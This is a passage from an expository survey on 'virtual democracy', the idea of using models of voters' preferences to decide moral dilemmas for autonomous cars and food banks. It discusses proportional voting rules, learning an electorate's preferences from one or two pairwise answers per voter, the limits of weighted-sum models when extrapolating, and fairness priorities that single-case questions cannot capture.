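The last rule picks a Borda winner, reduces the weight of the voters who contributed most to the winner's score, and repeats this until it has ranked every alternative. It did best throughout, which suggests that requiring fixed weights makes the results meaningfully worse. Borda beat the angular mean on two of the three data sets, although it often fell below the entitlement when the researchers selected small groups of sharply divided voters.

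Each of the 137 voters is entitled to agree with the machine on 0.7% of comparisons, so even a score of 1.9 means that the machine contradicts the worst-off voter more than 98% of the time. In a large electorate, a guarantee to each individual is worth little unless it grows with the number of people who hold similar views.

### One crash or a hundred

In a single crash with two alternatives, only one group of voters can get its choice. Following the majority satisfies the most voters, while a lottery would sometimes impose the choice that most people think is worse. Proportionality applies only to a series of decisions, so the argument for it depends on what those decisions have in common.

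The same voters are involved in every case. Someone who loses a single vote can hope to win the next, but a voter in a 40% minority knows that the machine will overrule her every time the dispute recurs, so she has little reason to accept the system. Automation makes her position worse because the result can be repeated across thousands of cases before she has a chance to persuade anybody. Giving the minority a share of the decisions also limits the damage if the majority turns out to be wrong.

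However, the people in the crashes are usually not the voters. Sequential Phragmén balances satisfaction between voters, so a pedestrian may die because the minority is due a turn, even though the car would have saved them in an identical crash a day earlier. That would be hard to justify to the pedestrian's family. The rule also treats every round as equally important, so a minority could receive its 40 decisions in cases it hardly cares about and lose the ones it cares about most. *Proportional Aggregation* leaves weighting by importance to future work.

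For crashes, the objection to treating identical cases differently seems decisive, which favours a fixed rule. A fixed rule can still give a minority some influence by letting it prevail in the kinds of case that matter most to it, as averaging does when the groups are not too far apart. But if all 100 cases are alike, any fixed rule decides them the same way, and then the majority has the better claim to decide the outcome.

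Food donations are different because the same organizations come back for each delivery, a loss in one round is usually small, and a later delivery can make up for it. Taking turns on these decisions shares out benefits as well as influence, so a designer has much less reason to let the same majority win every time.

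## How few answers per voter are enough to choose for the group

Every rule in the last section counts votes predicted for individual voters, and 14 answers are too few to predict one person's votes reliably. But choosing for the group may not require those predictions. If 700 of 1,000 voters prefer one alternative to another, an anonymous voting rule gives the same result whichever 700 they are. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge and colleagues study what a planner can learn about an electorate when each voter compares only one or two pairs of alternatives.

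### Voters and questions as directions

In their model, a voter's *type* is her weight vector θ, scaled to length 1, and her utility for an alternative with feature vector φ is θ·φ. Her choice between two alternatives depends only on the direction of the difference between their feature vectors, not its length, so each question is a vector q of length 1. She answers yes (1) if θ·q is at least zero, meaning q is within 90° of her type, and no (0) otherwise. In the basic version of the model, she never makes a mistake.

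Suppose that each possible outcome of a crash has two features, the number of people spared and the number of children among them. Suppose also that 70% of voters care only about people, so their type is (1, 0), and 30% care only about children, so their type is (0, 1). If the choice is between sparing five adults, (5, 0), and sparing four children, (4, 4), the difference is (1, −4), and 70% of the voters would spare the adults.

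### What one answer reveals

The planner asks each voter one question, drawn at random with every direction equally likely, and multiplies the question by the answer. A yes leaves the vector q, and a no leaves zero. For any voter, the average of these products over all directions is

average of (answer × q) = c × θ

where c depends only on the number of features.

The reason is symmetry. A voter who cares only about people says yes to every direction that offers more people. For each of these that leans towards more children, another leans equally far towards fewer, so the sideways parts cancel and leave a vector along her own type. With two features, the length of that vector is 1/π, or about 0.32. With d features, it is

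c = Γ(d/2) / (2√π × Γ((d + 1)/2))

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. This gives ¼ for three features and about 0.086 for 22.

Because c is the same for everybody, the average over the electorate is c times the average type. The table shows this calculation for the 70–30 electorate. Each row covers a quarter of all directions.

| What a yes would bring | Voters who say yes | Contribution to the average, in units of 1/(2π) |
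|---|---|---|
| More people, more children | 100% | (1, 1) |
| Fewer people, more children | 30% | (−0.3, 0.3) |
| Fewer people, fewer children | 0% | (0, 0) |
| More people, fewer children | 70% | (0.7, −0.7) |
| Total | | (1.4, 0.6) |

The total equals (0.7, 0.3)/π, and dividing it by c gives the average type, (0.7, 0.3), even though no voter has that type or answered more than one question.

The planner needs only the average type to find the alternative with the highest average utility. If 70% of voters count every person equally and the other 30% count only children, sparing five adults scores 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 and sparing four children scores 4 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3 = 4. The planner therefore spares the children, although 70% of voters would have spared the adults, because this choice is worse by only one person for the 70% and better by four children for the 30%.

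A planner who prefers majority rule can use the same answers, because the share of voters who say yes to a direction is the result of a two-way vote on it. In principle, one answer per voter is enough for Copeland's rule, which depends only on the majority in each pair, and for Borda, which scores an alternative by adding up its support against each rival. Plurality generally requires more than one answer per voter, because it depends on the share of voters who prefer an alternative to all its rivals at once.

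### Electorates that one answer cannot tell apart

Suppose half the voters always spare passengers and the other half always spare pedestrians. Their types are exact opposites, so the average type is zero and every question splits the electorate evenly. The same is true of an electorate with opposite views about young and old. But a planner who cares about inequality should treat the two electorates differently. If the car must choose between sparing a young pedestrian and an old one, voters in the first electorate don't mind which it spares, while either choice gives half the voters in the second what they least want.

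More generally, two voters of opposite types always give one yes and one no, so replacing them with another opposite pair would not change any result. Suppose 60% of voters favour passengers and 40% favour pedestrians. The answers would look the same if instead 20% favoured passengers, 40% favoured the young and 40% favoured the old.

The econometricians Gautier and Kitamura (2009) had already studied this problem in *Nonparametric Estimation in Random Coefficients Binary Choice Models*. If the questions cover every direction, opposite pairs are the only thing that cannot be detected from one answer per voter. When all the types lie in one half of the sphere, there are no such pairs, and one answer per voter identifies the whole distribution. The types lie in one half when everyone agrees on the sign of one weight, as when no buyer likes a higher price. This is also true in the 70–30 example,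 where everybody wants more people and more children, so no other electorate fits the table.

If voters sometimes answer by chance, an even split may not mean that they disagree. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, analyse a single question, where a 50–50 result could come from two firm camps, from voters who all guess, or from voters with no preference who have to pick something. Two different voters disagree half the time in all three cases, but asking the same people again reveals firm camps, because their members never contradict themselves, while guessers do so half the time. The test works only if voters answer afresh the second time instead of repeating what they remember saying.

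### A second answer, or a stronger one

Asking each voter two different questions can also distinguish electorates that look the same when each voter answers only one. For example, one question could ask voters to choose between young passengers and old pedestrians, and the other between old passengers and young pedestrians.

| Whom the voter spares | Electorate split over passengers and pedestrians | Electorate split over young and old |
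|---|---|---|
| Passengers both times | 50% | 0% |
| Pedestrians both times | 50% | 0% |
| The young both times | 0% | 50% |
| The old both times | 0% | 50% |

To measure such patterns in general, the planner draws two independent questions for each voter and multiplies the two answers by every product of an entry of q₁ and an entry of q₂. Averaged over the random questions, each result is c² times the product of the voter's two corresponding weights. Averaging over voters and dividing by c² gives the *second moment* of the electorate, which is the mean of every squared weight and every product of two weights. Together with the average type, it determines how much voters' utilities for any alternative vary.

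By the same method, k answers per voter give the kth moment, the averages of products of k weights. But Ge and colleagues prove that two answers per voter are enough to identify every moment, and therefore the whole distribution. Pairs of opposite types can't be detected from one answer per voter, but they cancel out in the average of any product of an odd number of weights, so one answer is enough to identify all the odd moments. A product of an even number of weights can be split into two odd products, such as four weights into three and one. The planner uses one answer for each part, multiplies the two results, and averages over voters.

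One answer per voter is also enough if the voter reports whether she *strongly* prefers the first alternative, meaning that θ·q exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, she feels strongly only about directions within 60° of her type. In an electorate split over passengers and pedestrians, half the voters then strongly prefer the passengers when the alternatives differ only in that feature, but nobody has a strong preference between young and old. The theorem holds for all thresholds except isolated values. With three features, one exception is 0.447, at which the answers don't determine part of the third moment.

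In this version, the planner must control the size of the difference between the alternatives as well as its direction, and all voters must mean the same thing by "strongly". Otherwise, a voter who uses the word freely would look like a different type from one who holds the same views but uses it sparingly.

### How many voters it takes

With a finite number of voters, the planner's estimates contain errors. The table shows how many voters Ge and colleagues prove are enough as the number of features, d, grows, leaving out constants and logarithms. In every row, halving the permitted error quadruples this number.

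| What the planner estimates | Answers per voter | Growth with the number of features |
|---|---|---|
| Average type | 1 | d |
| Second moment | 2 | d |
| Fourth moment | 4 | d² |
| Fourth moment | 2 | (d + 1)¹⁴ |

With enough voters, one answer from each is enough to estimate the average type accurately. When there are 22 features, the typical error is, by direct calculation, 0.1 with about 6,800 voters and about 0.007 with 1.3 million. If the error is at most ε and no alternative's feature vector is longer than B, the planner's choice falls short of the best average utility by at most 2εB.

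Learning the whole distribution may take far more voters. With 22 features, the last expression in the table gives an upper limit of about 10¹⁹ voters, more than a billion times the number of people alive. A better method might need far fewer. But Gautier and Kitamura's estimator, which works from one answer per voter when there are no opposite pairs, also needs many more voters as the number of features grows. For a fairly smooth distribution over 22 features, halving its error takes about 12 million times as many voters. The theorem about two answers therefore shows what information the data contain, but a planner with a realistic electorate should expect to learn only the first few moments. No bound exists yet for graded answers.

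### Choices that need more than the average

A planner who knows the second moment can already take inequality into account. In the 70–30 electorate, sparing five adults is worth 5 to the majority and nothing to the minority, for an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2.3. Sparing three children is worth 3 to everybody. Sparing the adults has the higher average, but if the planner subtracts half the standard deviation, its score falls to 2.4, below the 3 for sparing the children.

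This adjusted score is harder to estimate than the average. The upper bound on its error shrinks with the square root of ε, so halving that bound takes 16 times as many voters, rather than the four times as many needed for the average.

*Nash welfare*, the average logarithm of utility, penalizes very low utilities more heavily. It requires every utility to be positive, so it cannot be used for the five adults. If the highest utility is at most nine times the lowest, the first four moments determine Nash welfare to within 0.025.

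A planner may also want to pick a set of alternatives, with each voter judging the set by her favourite member. A chatbot could offer several replies, for example, although a car cannot use such a set. The general theorem is of little practical help here because it requires about 440 moments with 22 features, utilities of at most 1 and a permitted error of 0.1. Ge and colleagues list finding methods that need only a few moments as an open problem.

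### What the guarantees assume

All these results require questions from every direction. If some directions come up more often than others, the planner can correct for this by giving the answers to common questions less weight, as Gautier and Kitamura do. But weighting can't make up for directions that never come up, and the Moral Machine's questions leave out many. Its features are mostly small counts, and Gautier and Kitamura's main result excludes bounded or discrete features. Their remedy is to assume that all voters give such features the same weight, and it also requires other features that vary without limit. For the Moral Machine, this would mean assuming away the disagreement that the vote is supposed to settle.

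The second assumption is that utility is a weighted sum, so that more of a feature is always better or always worse for a given voter. A food bank may instead want a moderate amount of bread, and prefer whichever delivery comes closest to that. *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) studies voters of this kind, who each have an ideal point but share an unknown way of measuring distance from it. If each person answers far fewer questions than there are features, the planner generally can't learn anything about that shared measure, even with infinitely many people, unless the items have a simpler structure that the planner can exploit.

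Giving every type a length of 1 stops voters with very large weights from dominating the average, but it also assumes that all voters have the same amount at stake, which cannot be confirmed from their answers. If the 70% who count people cared twice as much as the 30% who count children, five adults would score 7.0 against 6.8 for four children, and the decision would be reversed.

The method tolerates mistakes if the chance of a mistake depends on the difference in utility in the same way for everyone. Otherwise, consistent voters gain influence. A voter who errs three times in ten contributes a vector only 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as long as that of a voter who never errs. If the 70% err that often and the 30% never do, the estimate becomes (0.28, 0.30), and the electorate appears to care slightly more about children than about people. This distortion is limited because no voter can contribute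 more than one who never errs.

### Knowing the electorate without knowing its members

Statisticians faced the same contrast between a population and its members long before virtual democracy. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) traces it to the 1960s, when Lord, working on psychological tests, studied how ability varies among people who each answered only a few questions.

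Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, illustrate this with a large number of coins, some of which may be biased. Someone flips each coin twice and finds that the four possible results (two heads, two tails, and one of each in either order) are equally common. Almost all the coins must then be fair, because biased coins would produce more matching pairs. The combined results are enough to learn about the whole collection, even though two flips are too few to learn much about any one coin.

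When every observation is of the same kind, as with t flips per coin, one can learn only the first t moments of the distribution of biases, so some uncertainty about it remains however many coins there are. Two answers per voter can identify everything in the model of Ge and colleagues because different voters answer different questions, and the weighted sum connects the answers.

Knowing about a population can improve a guess about one member. If nearly all the coins in a collection are fair, one that lands heads twice is almost certainly fair, even though the two flips alone suggest bias. The hierarchical model of Moral Machine voters uses the same reasoning, but it estimates dissenters' preferences as closer to their group's than they really are.

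In the 70–30 electorate, knowing the distribution perfectly may still reveal little about a particular voter. Both types give the same answer to half of all questions. If a voter was asked only one question and it was one of these, the best guess is that she cares about people rather than children, and this guess is wrong 30% of the time. The group's average utility is still exactly right. A voter with more varied preferences is even harder to predict, because two answers can sort voters into at most four groups.

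A planner who knew the whole distribution of voters' preferences could still draw artificial voters from it and have them vote under any rule, including Sequential Phragmén, which needs a record for each voter. Each type of voter would appear in the right proportion, but no real person could find her own model among them, check its predictions or correct them.

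## Extrapolating to cases unlike those asked about

The machine will have to decide cases that voters were not asked about, whether a planner models every voter or only the electorate. *Extrapolation* means predicting voters' choices in cases unlike those in the questions. It is risky because models that fit every answer a voter gave can make different predictions about cases she never saw.

Suppose a voter spares one child rather than one adult, but two adults rather than one child. Weights of 1.5 per child and 1 per adult fit both answers. The rules "spare the children, unless there are at least twice as many adults" and "spare the larger group, or the children if the numbers are equal" also fit both.

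| Case | Weights 1.5 and 1 | Children, unless adults are twice as many | Larger group, then children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 child or 1 adult | Child | Child | Child |
| 1 child or 2 adults | Adults | Adults | Adults |
| 10 children or 16 adults | Adults | Children | Adults |
| 10 children or 11 adults | Children | Children | Adults |

When one group contains only children and the other only adults, the "twice as many" rule works like a weighted sum in which each child counts as two adults and ties go to the adults. A question about three children and five adults would distinguish it from a weight of 1.5 per child.

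The "larger group" rule is harder to detect. No weights reproduce it for groups of every size, because any extra weight for children outweighs one additional adult once there are enough children. But a group on the Moral Machine has at most five characters, and up to that size, weights of 1.2 per child and 1 per adult give the same answer as the rule for any two groups of children and adults. The weights and the rule first favour different groups when the choice is between six children and seven adults, where the weights favour the children by 7.2 to 7. Even if a voter answered every possible Moral Machine question about children and adults without error, her answers would not show which of these two groups she would spare.

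### Where a good fit stops helping

Larger numbers are one source of trouble. Another is features that always vary together. Suppose a model has separate weights for crossing on green and crossing on red, and its data come only from dilemmas between two groups of pedestrians. If there are signals, one group always has a green light and the other a red, so the answers reveal only the difference between the two weights. They fit a voter who rewards people for obeying the signal just as well as one who punishes people for ignoring it. These voters may disagree when the car must choose between people crossing on green and people on the pavement, where no signal applies. (Dilemmas with passengers help to separate the weights, because passengers have no signal either.)

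New combinations of familiar features also cause problems. If a voter favours children and gives criminals less weight, a weighted sum makes both adjustments for a fifteen-year-old criminal, a character that does not appear in the Moral Machine. But the voter may think that youth excuses the crime.

A weighted sum also cannot express a threshold, such as the view that it matters whether a patient has dependants but not how many. It cannot express an interaction, in which one feature changes the effect of another, unless somebody adds a feature for it.

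Held-out accuracy reveals little of this, because the answers that researchers set aside come from the same kinds of question as the answers they fit. It is an average over those kinds:

held-out accuracy = sum over kinds of question of (share of the questions) × (accuracy on that kind)

No question on the Moral Machine pits six children against seven adults, so a wrong prediction about that case doesn't lower held-out accuracy. If 2% of the questions are of some kind, a model that gets all of them wrong loses only two percentage points, yet that kind of case may come up every day once the machine is in use. Missing a threshold or interaction within the range of the questions does lower held-out accuracy, but researchers will notice only if they have a better model to compare and enough answers to fit it.

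### What weighted sums missed

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) compares a simple baseline with a neural network on 15,226,477 Moral Machine decisions between two groups of pedestrians. The baseline is a weighted sum of the 20 character counts, with penalties for swerving and for crossing on red. It uses the same weights for everybody and has 22 adjustable numbers. The neural network, a program that passes its inputs through layers of simple units and can represent very complicated patterns, has more than 3,000.

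The researchers set aside about a fifth of the dilemmas for testing. The network did worse than the baseline with little data, but with the full data it predicted 76.8% of decisions correctly, compared with 75.6% for the baseline. Neither could have done much better than 80%, because people who saw the same dilemma disagreed and each model made one prediction for all of them.

The baseline made some very large errors, even though the gap was only 1.2 points. In one dilemma, a person was crossing on red in the path of the car, and an animal was crossing on green in the other lane. The baseline predicted that 70% of respondents would let the person die. Of the 2,541 people who answered, only 30% did, and the network predicted 27%. The baseline's penalties for swerving and for crossing on red added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. The respondents seem to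 have put people before animals regardless of the signal.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for the baseline's errors by comparing its predictions with the network's, because comparing them with the raw data was misleading. In the dilemma where the baseline's prediction was furthest from the data, 99.4% of 649 respondents had apparently chosen to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of respondents chose to kill the people, so the 99.4% figure was probably noise.

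The researchers then added features to the baseline by hand, starting with one for dilemmas between people and animals. After four rounds, the baseline matched the network's 76.8%. So a weighted sum can represent interactions if someone knows which ones to add. The basic features allow more than 11,000 three-way interactions, far too many to learn from 14 answers.

Experiments with 2,086 new participants confirmed several of these effects. Participants choosing between a person and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other people. In another experiment, participants chose between a child and an old person, and then between the same two with an adult added to each side. The added adults cancel out in a weighted sum, but the researchers predicted that they would matter when the child's side was crossing on red, and they did in three of four comparisons. People seem to excuse a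 child who crosses on red alone, but not one who crosses with an adult.

The network detects errors well within the range of the questions, but nothing in its design makes it reliable outside that range. Its units produce an output made of straight-line pieces. If the groups keep growing beyond the largest in the data, the output eventually follows a single straight line, and the data contain no answers to check that line against.

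### Rules instead of weights

Some researchers have replaced weights with the kinds of rule that people report using. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, let each feature have its own scoring function, h, and predict a choice between x and z by

P(x over z) = F([h₁(x₁) − h₁(z₁)] + … + [h_d(x_d) − h_d(z_d)])

where F turns the total into a probability. In a weighted sum, every h is a straight line. Here it can be any function that never changes direction, so it can jump at a threshold or level off. One feature may also change how the model scores the others.

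This form follows from a few assumptions about how a person chooses. One is that the effects of changing two features separately determine the effect of changing both. This assumption lets a model predict choices about combinations the voter never saw, but the predictions can be wrong if the assumption doesn't hold. The Moral Machine respondents who excused children only when no adult was with them violate the version of the assumption without interactions between features.

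Cousins and colleagues tested their model on choices between kidney patients. In one study, 15 people gave about 383 usable answers each, and in the other, 40 people gave about 330 each. The researchers fitted a model for each person to 70% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The new model was 90% accurate in both studies, while an ordinary weighted sum was 90% accurate in one and 89% in the other.

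They also simulated five voters who followed rules of thumb, such as giving a point to any patient with dependants and another to anyone who had waited more than six years. For these voters, the new model was 89% accurate and the weighted sum 85%. One real participant also appeared to use thresholds. The difference between no dependants and one mattered much more to this person than the difference between one and two, and the life gained from a transplant mattered only if the patient had no dependants. Even so, the new model was only slightly more accurate for this participant, at 78% compared with 76% for the weighted sum.

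The difference could be much greater outside the range of the study. Suppose a voter gives one point to a patient with any dependants and 0.4 points for each decade of life gained. Patients with zero, one and two dependants then get 0, 1 and 1 points for dependants, and the best-fitting straight line rises by 0.5 per dependant. Within this range, the line's error in the difference between two patients' points is at most 0.5.

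Now patient A has five dependants and would gain one decade, while patient B has one dependant and would gain three. The voter gives A 1.4 points and B 2.2, so she chooses B. The straight line gives A 2.9 and B 1.7, so it wrongly predicts that she chooses A. This error could not show up in the kidney data, because no patient in either study had more than two dependants.

The rule-based model doesn't make this mistake, but it doesn't predict the answer either. It learns a separate score for each value in the data, so it has no score for five dependants. Because the scores can't change direction, five dependants must count for at least as much as two if two count for more than none, but somebody still has to decide how much more.

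### Different models with nearly equal scores

Held-out accuracy hardly distinguishes between models when each person gives few answers. In *Learning Individual and Collective Priorities over Moral Dilemmas*, Mohsin, Kang and colleagues (2022) asked 673 people who should get the only life jacket on a crashing plane. Seven features described each passenger, including age, income and the chance of survival with and without the jacket. Each participant ranked two, three or four passengers at a time, which gave 30 pairwise comparisons per person.

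The researchers were particularly interested in *lexicographic* models, such as "larger group, then children", which decide by the most important feature on which two passengers differ and ignore the rest. For each person, they searched for the best-fitting order of features, which on average matched 79.8% of that person's answers. They take this as a sign that people may actually choose this way. The evidence is weak, because seven features allow 645,120 such rules, and the best of them would match well over half of a person's answers even if she had answered at random.

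The held-out results are more informative. A lexicographic model, fitted with a faster method to part of each person's answers, predicted 62% of the rest. Logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum, predicted 64%, and neural networks with one and two hidden layers predicted 65% and 64%. The same models matched 78% to 90% of the answers they were fitted to, so the extra flexibility mostly fitted noise.

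The table sets these results beside those for the Moral Machine and the kidney patients.

| Data | Answers used for fitting | Weighted sum | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Machine, pedestrians only | About 12 million, one model for everybody | 75.6% | Neural network, 76.8% |
| Life jackets | About 24 per person | 64% | Neural network, 65%; lexicographic, 62% |
| Kidneys, first study | About 270 per person | 90% | Rule-based, 90% |
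| Kidneys, second study | About 230 per person | 89% | Rule-based, 90% |
| Simulated users of rules | 700 per person | 85% | Rule-based, 89% |

With real people, no alternative is more accurate than the weighted sum by more than about a point. A designer can therefore use the simplest model if the machine will only handle cases like those in the questions. For other cases, accuracy gives the designer almost no reason to choose one model over another, although the choice may determine the outcome.

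Researchers who compare voting rules need thousands of test cases, so they extrapolate far beyond the cases people were asked about. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to the Moral Machine answers of each of 137 countries and applies them to 10,000 random pairs of alternatives. Every feature takes a random value between −1 and 1, so a typical alternative has a fractional amount of every feature, unlike any group on the Moral Machine website. Using such alternatives is reasonable for comparing policies under given preferences, but the results can't show what people in those countries would choose.

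### Models that take text as input

A designer who describes alternatives in words does not have to list their features. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) builds voter models from such descriptions, using a data set of more than 200,000 comparisons. A sentence encoder, which is a type of language model, turns the text of each option into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The method reduces the difference between two options' lists to 15 interpretable scales, then fits a weight on each scale for each of 2,387 people.

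Such a model can make a prediction about any text, including one unlike anything the person compared. But it is still a weighted sum, and it now relies on the encoder to determine which alternatives are alike. If two requests differ in a morally important way that barely changes their scores on the 15 scales, the model will treat them as nearly the same.

The people in this data set gave at least 20 answers each. For those near the minimum, a perfect fit would again be weak evidence, because by Cover's formula a model with 15 weights can fit about 99% of all possible patterns of 20 answers.

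Richer descriptions can also make it harder to model people individually. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, nine people discussed Moral Machine dilemmas with a dialogue system and each labelled 50 examples. For comparison with that system, the researchers trained neural networks on 30 of each person's labels. With lists of features as input, individual models were 79% accurate and pooled models 77%. With images, the individual models fell to 67%, while the pooled models stayed at 77%. Nine people are too few for precise estimates, but the result suggests that designers with complex inputs and few answers from each person will be tempted to pool people's answers.

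Two of the nine also said they fell back on intuition in particularly difficult scenarios, while another said their rules stayed the same throughout. So even a voter who explains her rule in her own words may abandon it in the unusual cases where the rule would be most useful to the machine.

### Errors that all the models share

Conitzer and colleagues hoped that combining many people's views would cancel out individual moral mistakes. Their argument may not extend to the mistakes a computer makes about people.

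The argument works if the computer's mistakes are independent. Suppose 60% of voters prefer A to B, and each predicted vote has a 30% chance of being wrong. The expected predicted support for A is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%. The lead shrinks from 20 points to 8, but A stays ahead. With 100 voters, the predictions elect A about four times in five, and with 1,000 voters, more than 99 times in 100. (As Kahng and colleagues showed, this can fail when errors are more common for some voters' preferences than for others.)

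Suppose that 1,000 voters all spare the larger group, or the children if the groups are the same size. For each voter, the computer fits a weight of 1.2 for a child and 1 for an adult. When six children face seven adults, it predicts that all 1,000 voters would spare the children, but they would all spare the adults. Adding voters would not help, and the unanimous result would look especially trustworthy.

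Real errors are probably a mixture. If the errors in voters' scores for a case have variance s², and any two voters' errors have a correlation of r, the variance of the average error is

s² × [r + (1 − r)/n]

where n is the number of voters. With no correlation, this shrinks towards zero as n grows. With a correlation of only 0.01, it never falls below s²/100, so 1.3 million voters give an average no more accurate than 100 voters with independent errors would.

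Many parts of virtual democracy could produce such a correlation. The models share a list of features, a mathematical form and a question format, and text-based models also share an encoder. If the features omit something most voters care about, all the models omit it. Baharav and colleagues found that fitted weights were fairly similar across voters in three data sets. This may show real agreement, but a shared omission could also make the models look more alike than the voters are.

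The way people answer difficult questions can also add shared errors. Flanigan and Si simulated people who gave random, biased or lexicographic answers when they could not decide. These answers made learning much worse by some measures and modestly worse by others. Errors from random answers would tend to cancel out across an electorate, but a bias that everyone shared would not.

Mohsin and colleagues provide one of the few direct tests of group predictions. In 28 scenarios, about 25 people ranked the same three passengers, and in another, all 673 people ranked the same four. This overlap let the researchers predict the winner of each vote from the individual models and check the result. The predictions were right between 34% and 62% of the time, depending on the model and the voting rule. Four of the ten results were between 34% and 38%, close to the 33% expected from guessing among three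 passengers, although the researchers call their results considerably better than guessing.

In the scenario with 673 voters, every model predicted the right winner under both plurality and Borda. The researchers suggest that the larger electorate reduced the noise. That is plausible, but this is only one case, and probably an easy one, because voters chose between three adults and a healthy five-year-old girl. The results don't confirm that errors cancel out or show how much of the error is shared.

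### Moral theories in extreme cases

Moral philosophers face a similar difficulty. According to one theory, the best population has the highest total well-being, and according to another, it has the highest average. When the number of people is fixed, the theories always agree, because a higher total means a higher average. They disagree when a million people with a well-being of 80 each are compared with a billion people with a well-being of 1 each. The larger population has a higher total, 1 billion versus 80 million, but a lower average. Nobody could tell which theory a person holds by asking only about populations of the same size.

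In his essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander compares moral views to railway lines that share a track for several stations and then separate. On the shared track, it makes no difference which train a passenger takes. He connects this to the statistical fact that two closely related measures usually have different extremes. People with a strong grip tend to have strong arms, but the person with the strongest grip seldom has the strongest arms.

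The philosopher Nick Beckstead, in his doctoral thesis *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), compares the search for moral principles to fitting a curve to data that contain errors. If intuitions about particular cases are unreliable, a simple principle that contradicts some of them may be better than a complicated one that fits them all.

This gives some support to simple models such as weighted sums. But Beckstead is looking for the right principles, while virtual democracy requires predicting what the voter would choose. If she would follow a complicated intuition, a simple model will mispredict her vote, even if the model's answer is easier to defend.

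The philosophical argument also suggests that she may have no settled view. Someone who has only compared small groups may never have had to decide whether the number of people always comes first or whether enough children can outweigh one more adult. In that case, she has no preference between the six and the seven for a better model to uncover, and any preference attributed to her will come from the designer's choice of model.

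### Asking more widely and knowing when to ask again

The most direct remedy is to ask about cases where the models disagree. Asking a voter to choose between six children and seven adults would distinguish the weights of 1.2 and 1 from the "larger group" rule in a single question, if the voter answers reliably. Active learning could find such questions, but only if the program compares different forms of model as well as different weights. The methods that Keswani and colleagues tested did not do this.

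Answers are harder to predict when the questions cover a wider range of cases. The life jacket survey covered ages from 5 to 72 and a wide range of survival chances, and with 30 comparisons per person, no model predicted more than 65% of the held-out answers. The first kidney study had only 81 possible patients, described by four features with three values each, and several models reached about 90%. The kidney participants also answered more than ten times as many questions, so the range of cases explains only part of the difference. Still, a designer with a fixed number of questions has to give up some accuracy on familiar cases to learn about unusual ones.

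Researchers could also test extrapolation by setting aside whole kinds of question instead of random answers. For example, they could fit a model to Moral Machine dilemmas with up to three characters on each side and test it on dilemmas with four or five. Agrawal and colleagues ran a weaker test, using dilemmas that were absent from the fitting data but generated by the same website. A model that failed on dilemmas with four or five characters would be a poor choice for larger groups. Passing would be encouraging but would not guarantee accurate predictions for groups of sixteen.

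A system can also fit several forms of model to each voter's answers and report when they lead to different decisions. If weighted sums predict 58 votes out of 100 for the adults and lexicographic rules predict 44, the voters' answers are not enough to determine which side would win, and reporting only the 58 would hide this.

Agreement between models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because the models may share a fault. In the life jacket study, the networks with one and two hidden layers chose the same winner in all 29 group scenarios under both voting rules, but under plurality that winner was right only 38% of the time. The models should therefore differ in their assumptions, though even then they will all fail to account for anything the list of features leaves out.

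When the models disagree, the machine can refer the case to a random sample of voters. The answers of 400 voters would usually be enough to estimate support for an alternative to within five percentage points, and they would also improve the models for later cases.

The machine needs a test for which cases to return to voters, because there are far too many unseen cases to return them all. A practical test would flag a case if a feature lies outside the range covered by the questions, if two features occur together for the first time, or if the models disagree about the winner. A strict test could send voters more questions than they have time to answer, but loosening it would leave more unfamiliar cases to the models.

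There may be time to ask voters about a food donation, but a car whose brakes have failed cannot wait for 400 people to vote. Its designers would have to search for disputed cases and put them to voters beforehand. For cases they failed to foresee, they would need a default that does not depend on the models, such as braking as hard as possible and staying in lane. That default would also determine who is hit, and voters would have had no say in it unless the designers had asked about it too.

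## What a forced choice between two outcomes leaves out

Asking voters to decide a disputed case helps only if choosing between two outcomes lets them express what they want. Some voters care less about any single case than about how the machine treats people over many cases, and questions about single cases may never reveal this.

### Fairness across cases

Suppose a voter wants deaths in crashes to fall equally on passengers and pedestrians. She is asked whether a car should spare one passenger or one pedestrian. Her answer depends on what the car does in other crashes, which the question leaves out. If the car usually spares passengers, for example, she would spare the pedestrian here.

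Flanigan and Si model voters who judge entire *decision rules*. A decision rule fixes the machine's choice in every case it may encounter. A *priority* ranks these rules by one consideration, such as how many people they save or how evenly they spread harm. A voter can hold several priorities, with weights that add up to 1.

To see what a priority implies about a single case, keep the machine's choices in all other cases fixed and change only this one:

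gap = u(y here, the rest unchanged) − u(z here, the rest unchanged)

Here u is the value of a decision rule according to the priority, and y and z are the two outcomes. A priority is *perfectly separable* if the gap is the same whatever the machine does elsewhere. Saving as many lives as possible is perfectly separable because sparing five people instead of two always saves three more. A priority is *inseparable* if the gap is positive for some choices elsewhere and negative for others, as it is for the voter who wants deaths shared equally. Other inseparable priorities are making sure that nobody does too badly in the long run, and treating people alike when they differ only in a protected characteristic.

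Random utility models that give each outcome its own score, including the weighted sums in earlier sections, cannot represent such priorities. Flanigan and Si prove that these models describe exactly the voters whose priorities are all perfectly separable and who can always decide.

### A priority that leaves no trace

In a version of one of their examples, a machine hands out two food parcels, and each can go to the voter's cousin or to a stranger. The voter weights equality at 0.9 and helping her family at 0.1.

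| Decision rule | Equality | Family | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parcels to the cousin | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| One parcel each (either way round) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Both parcels to the stranger | 0 | 0 | 0 |

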